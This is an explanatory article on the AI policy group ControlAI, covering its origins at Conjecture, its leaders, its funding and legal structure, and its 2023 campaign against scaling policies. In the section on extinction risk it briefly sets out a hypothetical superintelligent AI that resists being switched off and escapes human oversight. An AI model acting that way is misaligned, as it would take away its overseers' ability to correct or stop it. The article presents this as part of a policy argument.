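# ControlAI: its founding, its leaders and its turn to a ban on superintelligence

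## What ControlAI is and what a reader needs to know first

ControlAI is a non-profit campaign group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. Andrea Miotti, its chief executive, founded it in London in October 2023, and it has close ties to Conjecture, a company that works on AI alignment. Its staff do political work rather than engineering. According to ControlAI's *About Us* page, they draft laws, seek press coverage, make videos, organise events and try to influence policymakers. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page states that they have briefed lawmakers in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Germany, and its *2025 Impact report* sets out a plan to work in every G7 country.

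ControlAI's demand varies slightly by country. In the United States, it calls for a global prohibition. In Canada, its *Campaign Statement* asks the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" international ban, so that states could check each other's compliance. In Britain, it wants a domestic ban first, which it presents on its *UK ASI Draft Bill* page as a step toward an international agreement. The tone is urgent everywhere. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, an opinion piece for Time, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

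Before it made a ban on superintelligence its single demand, ControlAI campaigned on more immediate issues: the safety policies of AI companies, a European law close to completion, and deepfakes. Without knowing some terms, it is hard to judge why the group changed course or whether the change was wise.

### Superintelligence

People usually define superintelligence (also ASI, for artificial superintelligence) by comparing an AI with humans task by task. A signatory of an October 2025 call to stop superintelligence research, writing in Asia Times, described systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A chess program that beats every human at chess isn't superintelligent, because it can do nothing else. An AI could meet the definition without being conscious or malicious.

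Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means something weaker than superintelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. Journalists often conflate the two, as Fortune (2026) did in an article on ControlAI's British campaign. Much of the argument in 2023 was about AGI.

ControlAI has used several different definitions of superintelligence. *The Direct Institutional Plan* refers to systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined", while ControlAI's website now says "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". The statement for Canadian lawmakers instead describes what the systems could do: compromise national security on their own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. An AI that was superb at hacking and at copying itself might fit the Canadian wording while being far less intelligent than all of humanity combined. Such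 differences matter much more in a criminal statute than on a placard, and the bill that ControlAI later drafted has its own legal definition.

The House of Lords heard in January 2026 that the definition of superintelligence and whether it could be built were both still under debate, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). A week later Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords and leads ControlAI's campaign there, asked ministers when they expected superintelligence. Lord Leong, a government whip, replied that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to the transcript at Parallel Parliament (2026).

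### Extinction risk

Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. The term is narrower than "catastrophic risk", which also includes disasters that kill millions. It is mostly separate from the AI harms discussed most often, such as fraud, bias and lost jobs.

The argument for taking this risk seriously is roughly as follows. Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they only partly understand the result. *Do not accept*, a campaign site, likens the training to animal breeding. The system's aims may therefore differ from those its makers intended. In a weak system this is a nuisance, because its makers can notice the fault and retrain the system or switch it off. A system that was better than them at planning, hacking and persuasion could prevent that, and it would have a reason to, because being switched off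 gets in the way of almost any aim. Human survival would then depend on whether the system's aims happened to allow it.

Each step is open to challenge. People who expect researchers to learn how to give AI reliable aims, or who think even a very capable system could be contained, will not reach the conclusion. Accepting it also changes how one sees the international politics. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who took up ControlAI's bill, argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligent AI would be "a threat actor in its own right" rather than a weapon for a country to wield, and as dangerous to the country that built it as to any other. If he is right, a country gains nothing by winning the race to build one, and even the leading country has a selfish reason to want a ban.

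Campaigners who claim that experts share this worry rely heavily on a one-sentence open letter that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The letter called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (the handout *AI Safety Briefing* reprints the wording). ControlAI's website opens with a stronger claim, that top experts say the risk is "on par with nuclear war". The signatories agreed on a ranking of priorities, but did not say that the two dangers were equally large.

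### Alignment research and political campaigning

Alignment research is the technical work of making AI do what its makers intend. Researchers train models in new ways, test them for bad behaviour and try to understand what happens inside them. A political campaign about AI tries to get ministers, lawmakers and voters to take particular actions, and it succeeds when they do, whatever the state of the science.

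People who agree that alignment is unsolved can still disagree about what to fund. Some may want more researchers, while others may conclude that research will not finish in time and that governments must stop companies from building superintelligence in the meantime. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour argue that the main obstacle to a ban is ignorance, because most of the lawmakers and journalists they meet have never heard the danger explained in plain terms.

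The two activities are connected because, under some proposals, progress in alignment would eventually let a government lift a ban. The October 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, called for a prohibition until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, likewise proposes a halt until development can go ahead without the dangers it lists. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent most of its history on alignment.

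### Foundation models, training compute and scaling policies

A foundation model is a large AI model trained for general use, which many companies build products on. The same model may answer questions in a chatbot and write code in a programmer's editor. The final text of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls these "general-purpose AI models". ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* adds a claim to this definition, that developers cannot predict what the models will be able to do, which is an argument for regulating them.

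Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word fragments in its training data. Lawmakers like the measure because more compute has tended to produce more capable models and because developers can calculate it before training starts. But it only approximates capability, because the same number of operations produces a stronger model as methods improve.

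A Responsible Scaling Policy is a developer's own set of rules tying the training or release of stronger models to safety measures. Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pausing training or delaying release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for ControlAI's newsletter, Bilge (2026) explains that OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by how dangerous their abilities are, with "critical" as the top rating.

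### Three positions open to a campaign group in 2023

A group that took extinction risk seriously in 2023 could have pressed companies to adopt better safety rules. The main reason to do this is speed, because the companies have the models and most of the people who understand them, and they can change a procedure in weeks. A parliament may need years and may then write the wrong rule into law. Scaling policies were the leading example of company rules, and a campaigner taking this approach would have tried to make them stricter and to shame the companies that had none. The weakness is that a company can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage. *Do not accept* reports that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, on the ground that pausing made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. Nobody could have cited that in 2023, but the commercial pressure behind it was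 already clear.

Binding regulation addresses that weakness because a legal duty falls on every developer at once, so a careful company does not lose ground to a careless one. Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) records Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, telling the Lords in March 2024 that it was "time to legislate and to lead". In June 2026 he was still asking the government for its view on the case for a general AI law, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Some campaigners founded organisations to promote this position. One of them, the Center for AI Policy, set out to persuade the US Congress to pass strong AI safety legislation. Its usual donors later turned it down, and its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had to appeal publicly for money with thirty days left before it would have to close. The moderate position is therefore not necessarily the easy one to fund.

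"Regulation" also covers much that has nothing to do with extinction. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for protections along the whole AI supply chain. The committee's chair wanted a single regulator to enforce them, and redress for people harmed by AI decisions. A company could obey all such rules and still be trying to build superintelligence.

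The case for a halt or a prohibition is that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, its developer has no safety standard to meet, and only a rule against building it removes the danger. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, called such a rule the common-sense response, preferable to expecting the industry to stop gambling voluntarily.

Campaigners who share this reasoning still ask for different things. PauseAI UK (2026) wants a pause in frontier AI development, which means work on the most advanced models. ControlAI wants to outlaw superintelligence and leave other AI alone. It tells American lawmakers that it does not support moratoriums on data centres, because these do not address the extinction risk. In practice the two demands may differ less than they seem to. Developers would probably reach superintelligence by improving general-purpose models,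 so an effective ban would have to restrict some of that earlier work. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge that a prohibition would at a minimum slow the improvement of general-purpose AI significantly, and that countries would forgo economic and military advantages.

A campaigner can support both a ban on superintelligence and broader regulation of AI. The Direct Institutional Plan paired a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence with a licensing system for advanced AI. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) similarly proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and setting up a regulator to enforce the prohibition. Sobel supports both kinds of law. He introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, and six days later the human rights committee, which he chairs, published its call for broad AI regulation. A small group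 still has to decide which request to put first in a half-hour meeting with a politician.

### The sequence of events

ControlAI made that decision differently at different times.

- **October 2023:** Miotti founds ControlAI, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- **October–November 2023:** The group campaigns to stop the governments at the summit from endorsing Responsible Scaling Policies.
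- **November–December 2023:** It campaigns against a late attempt to exempt foundation models from the EU AI Act.
- **December 2023–June 2024:** It campaigns for a ban on deepfakes, AI-made voices, images or videos of real people that a reasonable viewer would take as real.
- **March 2025:** It publishes the Direct Institutional Plan, a strategy of putting extinction risk and its policy demands directly to lawmakers and other institutions.
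- **September 2026:** Sobel introduces a bill to prohibit superintelligence, which ControlAI drafted, in the House of Commons.

Much of ControlAI's change of course happened in the nine months between the deepfakes campaign and the Direct Institutional Plan. The group wrote *A Narrow Path*, its policy programme, and in November 2024 it began what it describes as systematic briefings of UK lawmakers on extinction risk. It also started asking those lawmakers to add their names to a public statement.

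The September 2026 bill is a private member's bill, a bill introduced by a lawmaker who is not a minister. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) explains that this rule lets a backbench MP make a short case for a new law. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists Sobel's motion for 8 September. Bills of this kind seldom become law without government support, and MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) noted on 7 September that members often propose them to raise awareness of an issue.

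## Founding the group: Andrea Miotti, Conjecture, legal form and money

ControlAI began among colleagues at Conjecture, an AI company. Miotti had worked on policy there, and Connor Leahy, its chief executive, was campaigning alongside ControlAI in the group's first month. How far a lawmaker or donor should trust ControlAI therefore depends partly on what Conjecture tried to build, whose money it spent, and whether its owners stood to gain from laws that would hold back their rivals.

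### From EleutherAI to Conjecture

Leahy first drew attention in 2019, when as an undergraduate he tried to rebuild GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was then withholding from the public. In July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, an online volunteer collective. They wanted to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, and release their version for free, because they believed outside researchers could not study the safety of models they couldn't access. By February 2022 they had released a model with 20 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a network), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

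*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published in June 2023 by two anonymous critics, argued that some of the people around EleutherAI cared more about having strong models than about safety. The critics describe themselves as a technical AI safety researcher and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, a movement whose donors pay for much AI safety work. According to them, a company that lent EleutherAI computing power later sold access to its models, and Emad Mostaque recruited much of the first team of Stability AI, which makes image generators, from EleutherAI's chat server. Mostaque himself said that EleutherAI had "basically split into two", with the people who wanted to build more capable models going to Stability and the alignment people to Conjecture.

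Leahy and Black founded Conjecture with Gabriel Alfour, who had run Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people working on the core software of the cryptocurrency Tezos. Accounts of the founding year differ because four people were at work by late 2021, but the company dates from 9 March 2022, according to Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of the company's public filings. Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, according to the EA Forum's entry on Conjecture (the forum is effective altruism's main discussion site). Leahy was chief executive, Alfour chief operating officer and Black chief technology officer, according to Plural, a venture capital firm that invested in Conjecture through its partner Ian Hogarth.

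Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. They included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe; Daniel Gross, co-founder of a start-up accelerator; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Conjecture's founders argued that a for-profit company could "scale investment quickly" and still leave them free to do alignment research. The anonymous critics report that Conjecture also sought a further round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, so that it could be an alignment research organisation, and relied more on venture capital when that round largely failed.

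### What the company did with the money

Until November 2022 Conjecture worked mainly on interpretability (trying to work out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity) and on more conceptual questions. Its most popular essay, on "simulators", proposed thinking of a language model as something that can play many characters, none of which has to be the model's own. The leaders then switched to a new programme, cognitive emulation. They aimed to build AI systems of limited power that would reason in roughly human steps, so that people could follow how a system reached its answer, which they may not be able to do with a conventional model.

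Several interpretability researchers left after the switch. Outsiders could not easily judge the new programme because Conjecture withheld the details under its infohazard policy, its internal rules against spreading ideas that might speed up dangerous AI. Under those rules, only Leahy could see every project. The company also needed revenue, and in early 2023 it released Verbalize, a transcription tool. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products by then.

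Conjecture did other things that later mattered to ControlAI. Leahy often appeared in the press and talked to British policymakers. Adam Shimi, now a policy researcher at ControlAI, ran an incubator at Conjecture called Refine, which was meant to produce independent alignment researchers with their own agendas. The critics read his retrospective as showing that it failed.

### The anonymous critique and Conjecture's reply

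Most of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* concerns Conjecture's research, which the critics considered worse than an average machine learning conference paper. They complained of isolated observations that nobody followed up, evidence that looked cherry-picked, and confident claims with little support. Conjecture's leaders agreed that their output had been weak and had written so themselves. The verdict now looks harsh in one respect, because Conjecture researchers had published early work on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic and OpenAI later applied to large models. Sparse autoencoders separate a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

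The critics' charges about honesty matter more than these for judging whether the same people can run a political campaign. The critics wrote that they had heard credible complaints about Leahy's dealings with funders. One researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, when it worked mainly on safety. They had also heard that Conjecture overstated its standing in the field to government, and that its outreach was reducing goodwill among policymakers. They advised it to stop approaching important people unilaterally. Readers cannot check these claims because the critics named neither their sources nor themselves.

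The oldest and best-documented charge concerns Leahy's 2019 announcement that he had replicated GPT-2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On one test, OpenAI's full-size model scored 18.34 and its smallest 29.41, while Leahy's, nominally the same size as the largest, scored 43.79. He later admitted that he had let training and test data mix and had drawn his samples from a half-trained version. His model did not replicate GPT-2, though the critics acknowledge that it was still an impressive thing for a student to build.

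They also faulted him for changing his mind about releasing models. He published code and smaller models in 2019, argued in 2021 that releasing large ones would help alignment, and by July 2022 had adopted one of the most secretive policies at any AI company. This is weaker evidence against him than the critics suggest, because models became much more capable over those three years, and someone who believes that more capable models are more dangerous should become more secretive about them.

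Conjecture's executives called the document a "hit piece". They objected that nobody can answer an accusation about a private conversation without the details. They also alleged that most of the content came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with about fifteen people who were allocating grants for the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund. The critics denied this and said that more than 90 per cent of the content was public information and their own impressions. But they removed one conversation and some figures on growth plans, softened the tone, and made clearer that Leahy had owned up to the 2019 mistake. In the comments, one reader thought it unfair to judge a laboratory doing high-risk research by its early results, and another asked what else a funder could judge it by.

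The warning about goodwill matters most for ControlAI because it was partly a prediction, and there is now some evidence on it. According to *Andrea Miotti*, ControlAI's official biography of him, more than 100 lawmakers support the group's campaign in the British Parliament. That much support would be unlikely if the team alienated most politicians it met, but the figure doesn't show how many officials the team has put off.

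### Why Conjecture's leaders moved into policy

In March 2023 Leahy signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause on training models stronger than GPT-4. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The reply to the critics that June contains the reasoning behind ControlAI's later demand.

The critics had accused Leahy of feeding "race dynamics", meaning competition that pushes every company to go faster than it otherwise would. Conjecture's executives thought this diagnosis was wrong. They believed OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to, not because investors or the market had forced them. Companies that race only because others do might agree to slow down together, but someone outside would have to stop companies that want superintelligence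 itself. The executives wrote that anyone serious about ending the race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence" and oppose the organisations trying to build it.

They supported the diagnosis with two company charters that named AGI as the goal and an Anthropic pitch deck, which predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The prediction supports their diagnosis less than they seem to have thought, because a company afraid of losing a race would write the same thing. Both motives were probably at work, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much each mattered. A ban would address either motive, so the case for a ban does not depend on the executives being right about motives, although the case for ignoring softer measures does.

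Leahy had also lost confidence in the technical alternative. In a talk at MIT in March 2023, he argued that interpretability, the field his own company had started in, faced serious barriers to making superintelligence safe and would by default do more harm than good. He wrote about the talk on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the AI safety field publishes. In another post, he and Alfour complained that too many of the people they had consulted on a pause, including investors, politicians and safety researchers, thought a halt to AGI would be great but then found reasons to pursue something else.

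A shortage of money may also have encouraged the move to campaigning. The critics believed that Conjecture's growth slowed in 2023 because it could not raise enough to expand, and a campaign costs less because it needs only a few salaries and no computing cluster. But nobody involved has given this as a reason, and the reply shows that the leaders already had a political reason.

As that reply shows, Conjecture's leaders were publicly recommending a ban four months before ControlAI existed, yet ControlAI's first campaigns asked governments for considerably less. ControlAI's founding circle therefore already believed in a ban when the group later began to campaign for one. They had changed their minds only about what was worth asking of politicians.

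### October 2023

Accounts disagree about whether ControlAI started in October or November 2023. They also disagree about who founded it, with some describing Leahy as a co-founder.

October 2023 is the correct start date for the campaign. On 20 October the Guardian published Leahy's warning that the summit at Bletchley Park might achieve very little, and by then he was working with ControlAI to get governments to pause the development of AGI. A November date may reflect the summit, which took place at the start of that month. The British company's registration date may differ from the campaign's start date, since campaigners can begin work before they register a company.

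ControlAI names only Miotti as its founder. When Leahy joined the staff in 2026, he likewise described his earlier role as that of an adviser. He was far better known than Miotti in 2023 and did much of the talking, which is probably how the other version arose. It is fair to say that Miotti founded the group and Leahy was closely involved from the beginning.

Miotti's official biography begins with ControlAI and leaves out Conjecture. It lists outlets that have carried his commentary, including Time, the Guardian, Nature, the BBC and Sky News.

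Conjecture already had an office, a policy operation and a chief executive whom journalists liked to call, but a separate non-profit had advantages for campaigning. A company with outside shareholders has to explain to them why it is spending their money on trying to change the law, and few donors want to give to a for-profit. Politicians are also likely to listen differently to a non-profit than to a start-up with a product on sale. The drawback was that the new group could look like a front for Conjecture, a suspicion the company could have avoided by campaigning under its own name.

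### The end of Conjecture

Conjecture kept operating for more than two years after ControlAI's launch. According to Endole, Black resigned as a director on 20 December 2023, leaving Leahy as the only one. Its staff fell from 25 to 21 during 2024.

The 2024 accounts show that the company's cash fell by £4.8 million over the year, to £2.86 million. At that rate it would have run out around August 2025. Endole still listed the company as active in January 2026, so it had either cut its spending or received more money.

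In the same accounts, Conjecture's liabilities fell from about £21 million to £376,000, and its net assets rose from roughly minus £12 million to plus £4 million, although the company was spending heavily that year. The reason is unclear. Investors may have put their money in as loans that later turned into shares, since accountants can book such loans as debt until they convert. Conjecture filed resolutions and articles of association in January 2024, which fits this explanation. If so, investors had put in a good deal more than the $10 million the critics knew of. But Endole lists only one shareholder, and a conversion should have produced several. The critics had understood in 2023 that venture capitalists owned about a third of the company.

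In March 2026 Leahy announced in a written retrospective that Conjecture was drawing to a close and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director. No one took over the project from him, because it ended when his time as chief executive did. Ending the project did not in itself dissolve the legal company, which can remain in existence for years while its directors settle its affairs.

### Who moved across

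The overlap in people is substantial, and most of it is at the top.

| Person | At Conjecture | At ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| Andrea Miotti | Worked on policy | Founder and chief executive since 2023 |
| Connor Leahy | Co-founder; chief executive until 2026 | Adviser; US director since March 2026 |
| Gabriel Alfour | Co-founder; chief operating officer | Co-author of strategy papers; no post on the staff page |
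| Sid Black | Co-founder; chief technology officer; director until December 2023 | No post on the staff page |
| Adam Shimi | Ran the Refine incubator | Policy researcher |

Alfour's position is the least formal. He has written with Miotti about how ControlAI should spend its money, and *The Compendium*, a long statement of the case against the race to AGI, lists him as an author with Leahy, Miotti, Shimi and Chris Scammell. A politician who met any of them in 2024, whether through ControlAI or Conjecture, would have been meeting the same group of friends and colleagues.

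Below them, ControlAI has mostly hired its own people. Its staff page lists nine, including Mathias Bonde, head of advocacy, Sophie Toura, who leads operations, and Max Salmon, campaigns strategist. Nobody listed has the title of head of policy. Leticia García Martínez is senior policy adviser for the UK and Max Hernandez-Zapata is policy adviser for the US, while three others, Max Winga, Tolga Bilge and Shimi, do policy analysis and research. None of the nine has a technical title. The page omits Leahy and Luciana Berger, who runs the campaign in the House of Lords, so the team is larger than nine. Conjecture at its peak was more than twice the size of ControlAI.

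There is no comparable sign that Conjecture and ControlAI have shared premises. Conjecture's registered office has been at 201 Borough High Street in London since September 2022. ControlAI's American arm gives an address on Massachusetts Avenue in Washington, and its British company's privacy notice gives only an email address.

### Two legal forms

ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States. Both are non-profit forms suited to an organisation that aims to change the law.

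A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. They promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. They can usually appoint and remove the directors, which gives them ultimate power, so a prospective donor has reason to ask who they are. The critics of Conjecture singled out an arrangement in which the founders held most of the votes and one man could see every project. Power in a campaign group can be just as concentrated if its founder is its only member.

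ControlAI chose not to become a charity, giving up the tax advantages to avoid the restrictions on political purposes. Charities pay less tax, their donors get tax relief, and many foundations prefer to fund them. But a charity in England and Wales cannot have a political purpose, which includes changing the law, and it may campaign only to further a charitable purpose. A group that exists to get superintelligence banned would struggle to pass that test.

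British law requires little disclosure. The company must file accounts and name its directors and anyone who controls it, but a small company can file very brief accounts and need not name its donors. The statutory register of lobbyists covers consultants who contact ministers or the most senior officials for paying clients, so an organisation's own staff can meet any number of MPs without appearing on it. However, ministers publish lists of their meetings with outside groups, and members of both Houses of Parliament must declare payments and sizeable gifts in their registers of interests.

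The American form gives similar freedom with somewhat more paperwork. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation and may spend all its money on lobbying, provided the lobbying serves its stated purpose. It may also support candidates, as long as that does not become its main activity. An ordinary American charity, a 501(c)(3), must keep lobbying to a limited share of its work and stay out of elections. Donors to a 501(c)(4) again get no tax relief, because they cannot deduct their gifts as charitable donations. The organisation must publish an annual return with its income, its spending and the pay of its leading staff, but not the names of its donors. Once its employees do enough lobbying, separate federal rules also require it to register and report its lobbying costs every quarter. Those reports will give a better measure of ControlAI's effort in Washington than anything comparable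 gives of its effort in London.

### What the German register reveals about the money

ControlAI's American arm joined the lobby register of the German parliament, the Bundestag (2026), on 19 January 2026 and updated its entry in November. Miotti is the only person listed in the entry as authorised to lobby. For February to December 2025, ControlAI declared between €110,001 and €120,000 in donations, no public grants above €10,000, and no spending or staff time on lobbying.

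The zero covers only spending on lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government, as German law defines it, so it doesn't include what ControlAI spent in Washington or London. It is also for the year before the group registered. ControlAI says it has briefed German lawmakers, but those briefings may have come later, or the British company may have paid for them. The next annual figure will be a better measure of the group's spending on lobbying in Germany.

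Virtually all of the American arm's money came from a single unrestricted gift by "Secure Future Research", its only listed donor. According to ControlAI's *Privacy Policy*, Secure Future Research Ltd is the registered name of the British company that does business as ControlAI, so the donor was almost certainly the American arm's own British sister company. The entry satisfies the rules but doesn't show where the money originally came from. The British company also files its accounts under the name Secure Future Research Ltd.

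The sum would pay for no more than one or two experienced policy staff in Washington for a year. That suggests the American operation either barely existed in 2025 or relied largely on staff paid by the British company. The secrecy about donors matters more as the budgets grow, and Miotti, Amadori and Alfour have written a plan that assumes $50 million a year.

ControlAI's entry in the Bundestag register is also milder than its public message. In the entry, the group says it aims to promote safety standards and oversight for advanced AI, and to discuss suitable forms of regulation with policymakers. It does not mention a ban, so a German official who read only the entry would not learn that ControlAI wants one. Register entries are often bland, which may be all that explains the difference.

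### Did Conjecture stand to gain?

In October 2023 Conjecture had investors, a product on sale and plans for more products built on its own language models. A group founded by someone from its policy side then began asking governments to constrain the biggest AI developers. A rival executive could reasonably ask whether the group was campaigning for safety or lobbying for a competitor.

Conjecture's business does not fit the simple version of the charge, that the company wanted to hold back its competitors. Its product Verbalize competed with transcription services such as Otter and Fireflies, and the critics thought it no more powerful than transcription models that were already free to use. They also predicted that Conjecture might end up building its products on models rented from OpenAI or another leader, in which case laws that slowed those suppliers would have hurt Conjecture too. A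 ban on superintelligence would also have applied to Conjecture itself.

A subtler version is more plausible. Conjecture promoted cognitive emulation, a kind of AI that people could supposedly keep under control. A law against uncontrollable AI would have left it legal while banning the main alternative, and investors might then have paid more for a share in Conjecture. But if Leahy sincerely believed that the usual approach could kill everyone, he would also have built something different and asked governments to stop the rest. His position in 2023 therefore can't be used to tell conviction from self-interest.

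Leahy's later choices are better evidence about whether he used the campaign to raise the company's value. He let the company end and took a job at the non-profit, where there are no shares to own. Someone trying to profit from the company would be unlikely to do that. He did not have much left to give up by 2026, given how fast the company's cash had gone in 2024, but this also means that the campaign had not brought whatever commercial benefit it was supposed to bring.

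It is unclear whether Conjecture paid any of ControlAI's early bills. The German entry shows no gift from Conjecture in 2025, and Endole's summary mentions none, though a summary of brief accounts would probably not include one. Any help in kind, such as shared staff or a few months of free desk space, might never have appeared in anyone's accounts.

Lawmakers were entitled to know about the overlap while Conjecture was still trading, whatever the motives behind it. Miotti's current biography omits Conjecture, but that is not evidence of what he told people in 2023, when Leahy was appearing in the press under the names of both organisations. The conflict of interest has largely ended now that the company is closing. If anyone has an undisclosed interest, they would be among the donors to Secure Future Research Ltd, and neither British nor American law requires ControlAI to name them.

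## Influencing a summit: the campaign against scaling policies at Bletchley Park, 2023

ControlAI's first target was the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The summit suited a group only weeks old. Governments were about to sign their first joint statement on the risks of AI, so changing one sentence could affect many countries at once, and the host's officials and the national press were within easy reach in London. But there was very little time. Bloomberg obtained a draft dated 16 October, and officials planned to settle the final wording by 25 October, according to The Japan Times (2023).

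Scaling policies were already on the agenda. In September, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, had asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023), which the company also sent as a letter on 5 October, lists "Responsible Capability Scaling" first among its nine topics. ControlAI wanted to stop the summit from giving international approval to rules the companies had written for themselves.

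### The argument over scaling policies

Many safety researchers welcomed these rules. ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made the fullest case for them in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The paper asks a developer to state which test results would make it unsafe to continue, what protections it needs, how it will run the tests, what it will do if a model crosses a limit too early, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its word. For example, if a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to stop users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to stop developing models with such abilities until it could.

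People who think AI is extremely dangerous and people who think it is too early to worry can both accept such a policy, because development stops only when the tests find danger. ARC Evals also expected the companies' experience to help governments write better rules later.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who did much of the thinking behind the idea, estimated that a very good policy might cut the risk tenfold. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he agreed that a global, enforced pause that included computing hardware would cut it further, but he thought governments were unlikely to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger. He expected voluntary policies to make regulation easier but did not see them as a substitute for it. He conceded that the name might be wrong, because people could reasonably object that a private company causing a 1 per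 cent risk of extinction is not "responsible".

ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argues that the policies would in reality let companies make their models more powerful "without limits or guardrails". This misdescribes what ARC Evals proposed, since limits come first on its list, but it is more convincing as a prediction. A company with such a policy sets its own limits and runs its own tests, and Christiano himself wanted better independent oversight than Anthropic's arrangement, under which its board approved any changes. ARC Evals also suggested letting a developer carry on if it had tried everything else and thought its rivals' progress too dangerous, provided it openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. In 2026 Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its commitment to pause, so ControlAI's objection looks stronger now than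 it did in 2023.

The dispute turned personal on 24 October, when Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused safety researchers of privately believing that all progress towards AGI should already have stopped, while publicly putting more effort into praising scaling policies. Christiano replied in the comments that he had never hidden his views. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, countered that many of the accused thought measures short of a pause could bring the risk below 10 per cent. He himself thought that good scaling policies required by a regulator could bring it below 5 per cent.

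Joe Collman, who had more sympathy for the post, asked why anyone was confident that a scaling policy would ever trigger a pause, since a company could always argue that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can write tests that warn in time and that a company cannot argue its way around. ARC Evals acknowledged that it was not certain such tests were possible.

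### Interviews, advertising and an opinion article

ControlAI's list of press coverage begins on 20 October with Leahy's warning about the summit in the Guardian. A day later, the Sun reported that a "tech boss" had put the chance of AI destroying human civilisation at 25 per cent. The Daily Star ran a similar headline, which put "One in four chance" and "catastrophically wrong" in quotation marks but not "destroys us all". ControlAI similarly equates catastrophe with extinction on its own page, where it says that the big companies admit to a 10 to 25 per cent chance of AGI wiping out humanity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given that range in an interview that month, but he was estimating the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which need not mean extinction.

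The advertising was harsher. Eric Neyman, a colleague of Christiano's, described it in the comments on Leahy and Alfour's post. A truck circled Parliament Square playing a video in which Christiano gave a 50 per cent overall chance of doom and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The truck had "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control" written on the back. A Twitter post used distorted colours to make Amodei look sinister, which reminded Neyman of political attack advertisements.

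Neyman saw the truck as an attack on Christiano, who held no public office, and thought ControlAI should have asked Christiano's permission. Another commenter thought the quotations were accurate and their use normal, but worried that viewers would think the people shown agreed with the rest of the campaign. ControlAI's best material came from people who had spoken candidly about the danger, but the campaign gave others in their position a reason to be less candid.

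ControlAI's website also named nobody on 18 October, according to another commenter, and only later identified Miotti as director and disclosed that he also worked at Conjecture. One reader defended anonymous political speech as a protection against unfair retaliation. That defence is reasonable for a private citizen but weaker for a group trying to change government policy, because officials need to know whose interests the group represents.

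Miotti appeared on GB News on 29 October. On 30 October he published an opinion article in the Daily Mail that urged leaders to resist the "siren calls" of big technology companies. If officials had kept to their timetable, the joint statement was finished by then, so the article could affect only what politicians said about the statement.

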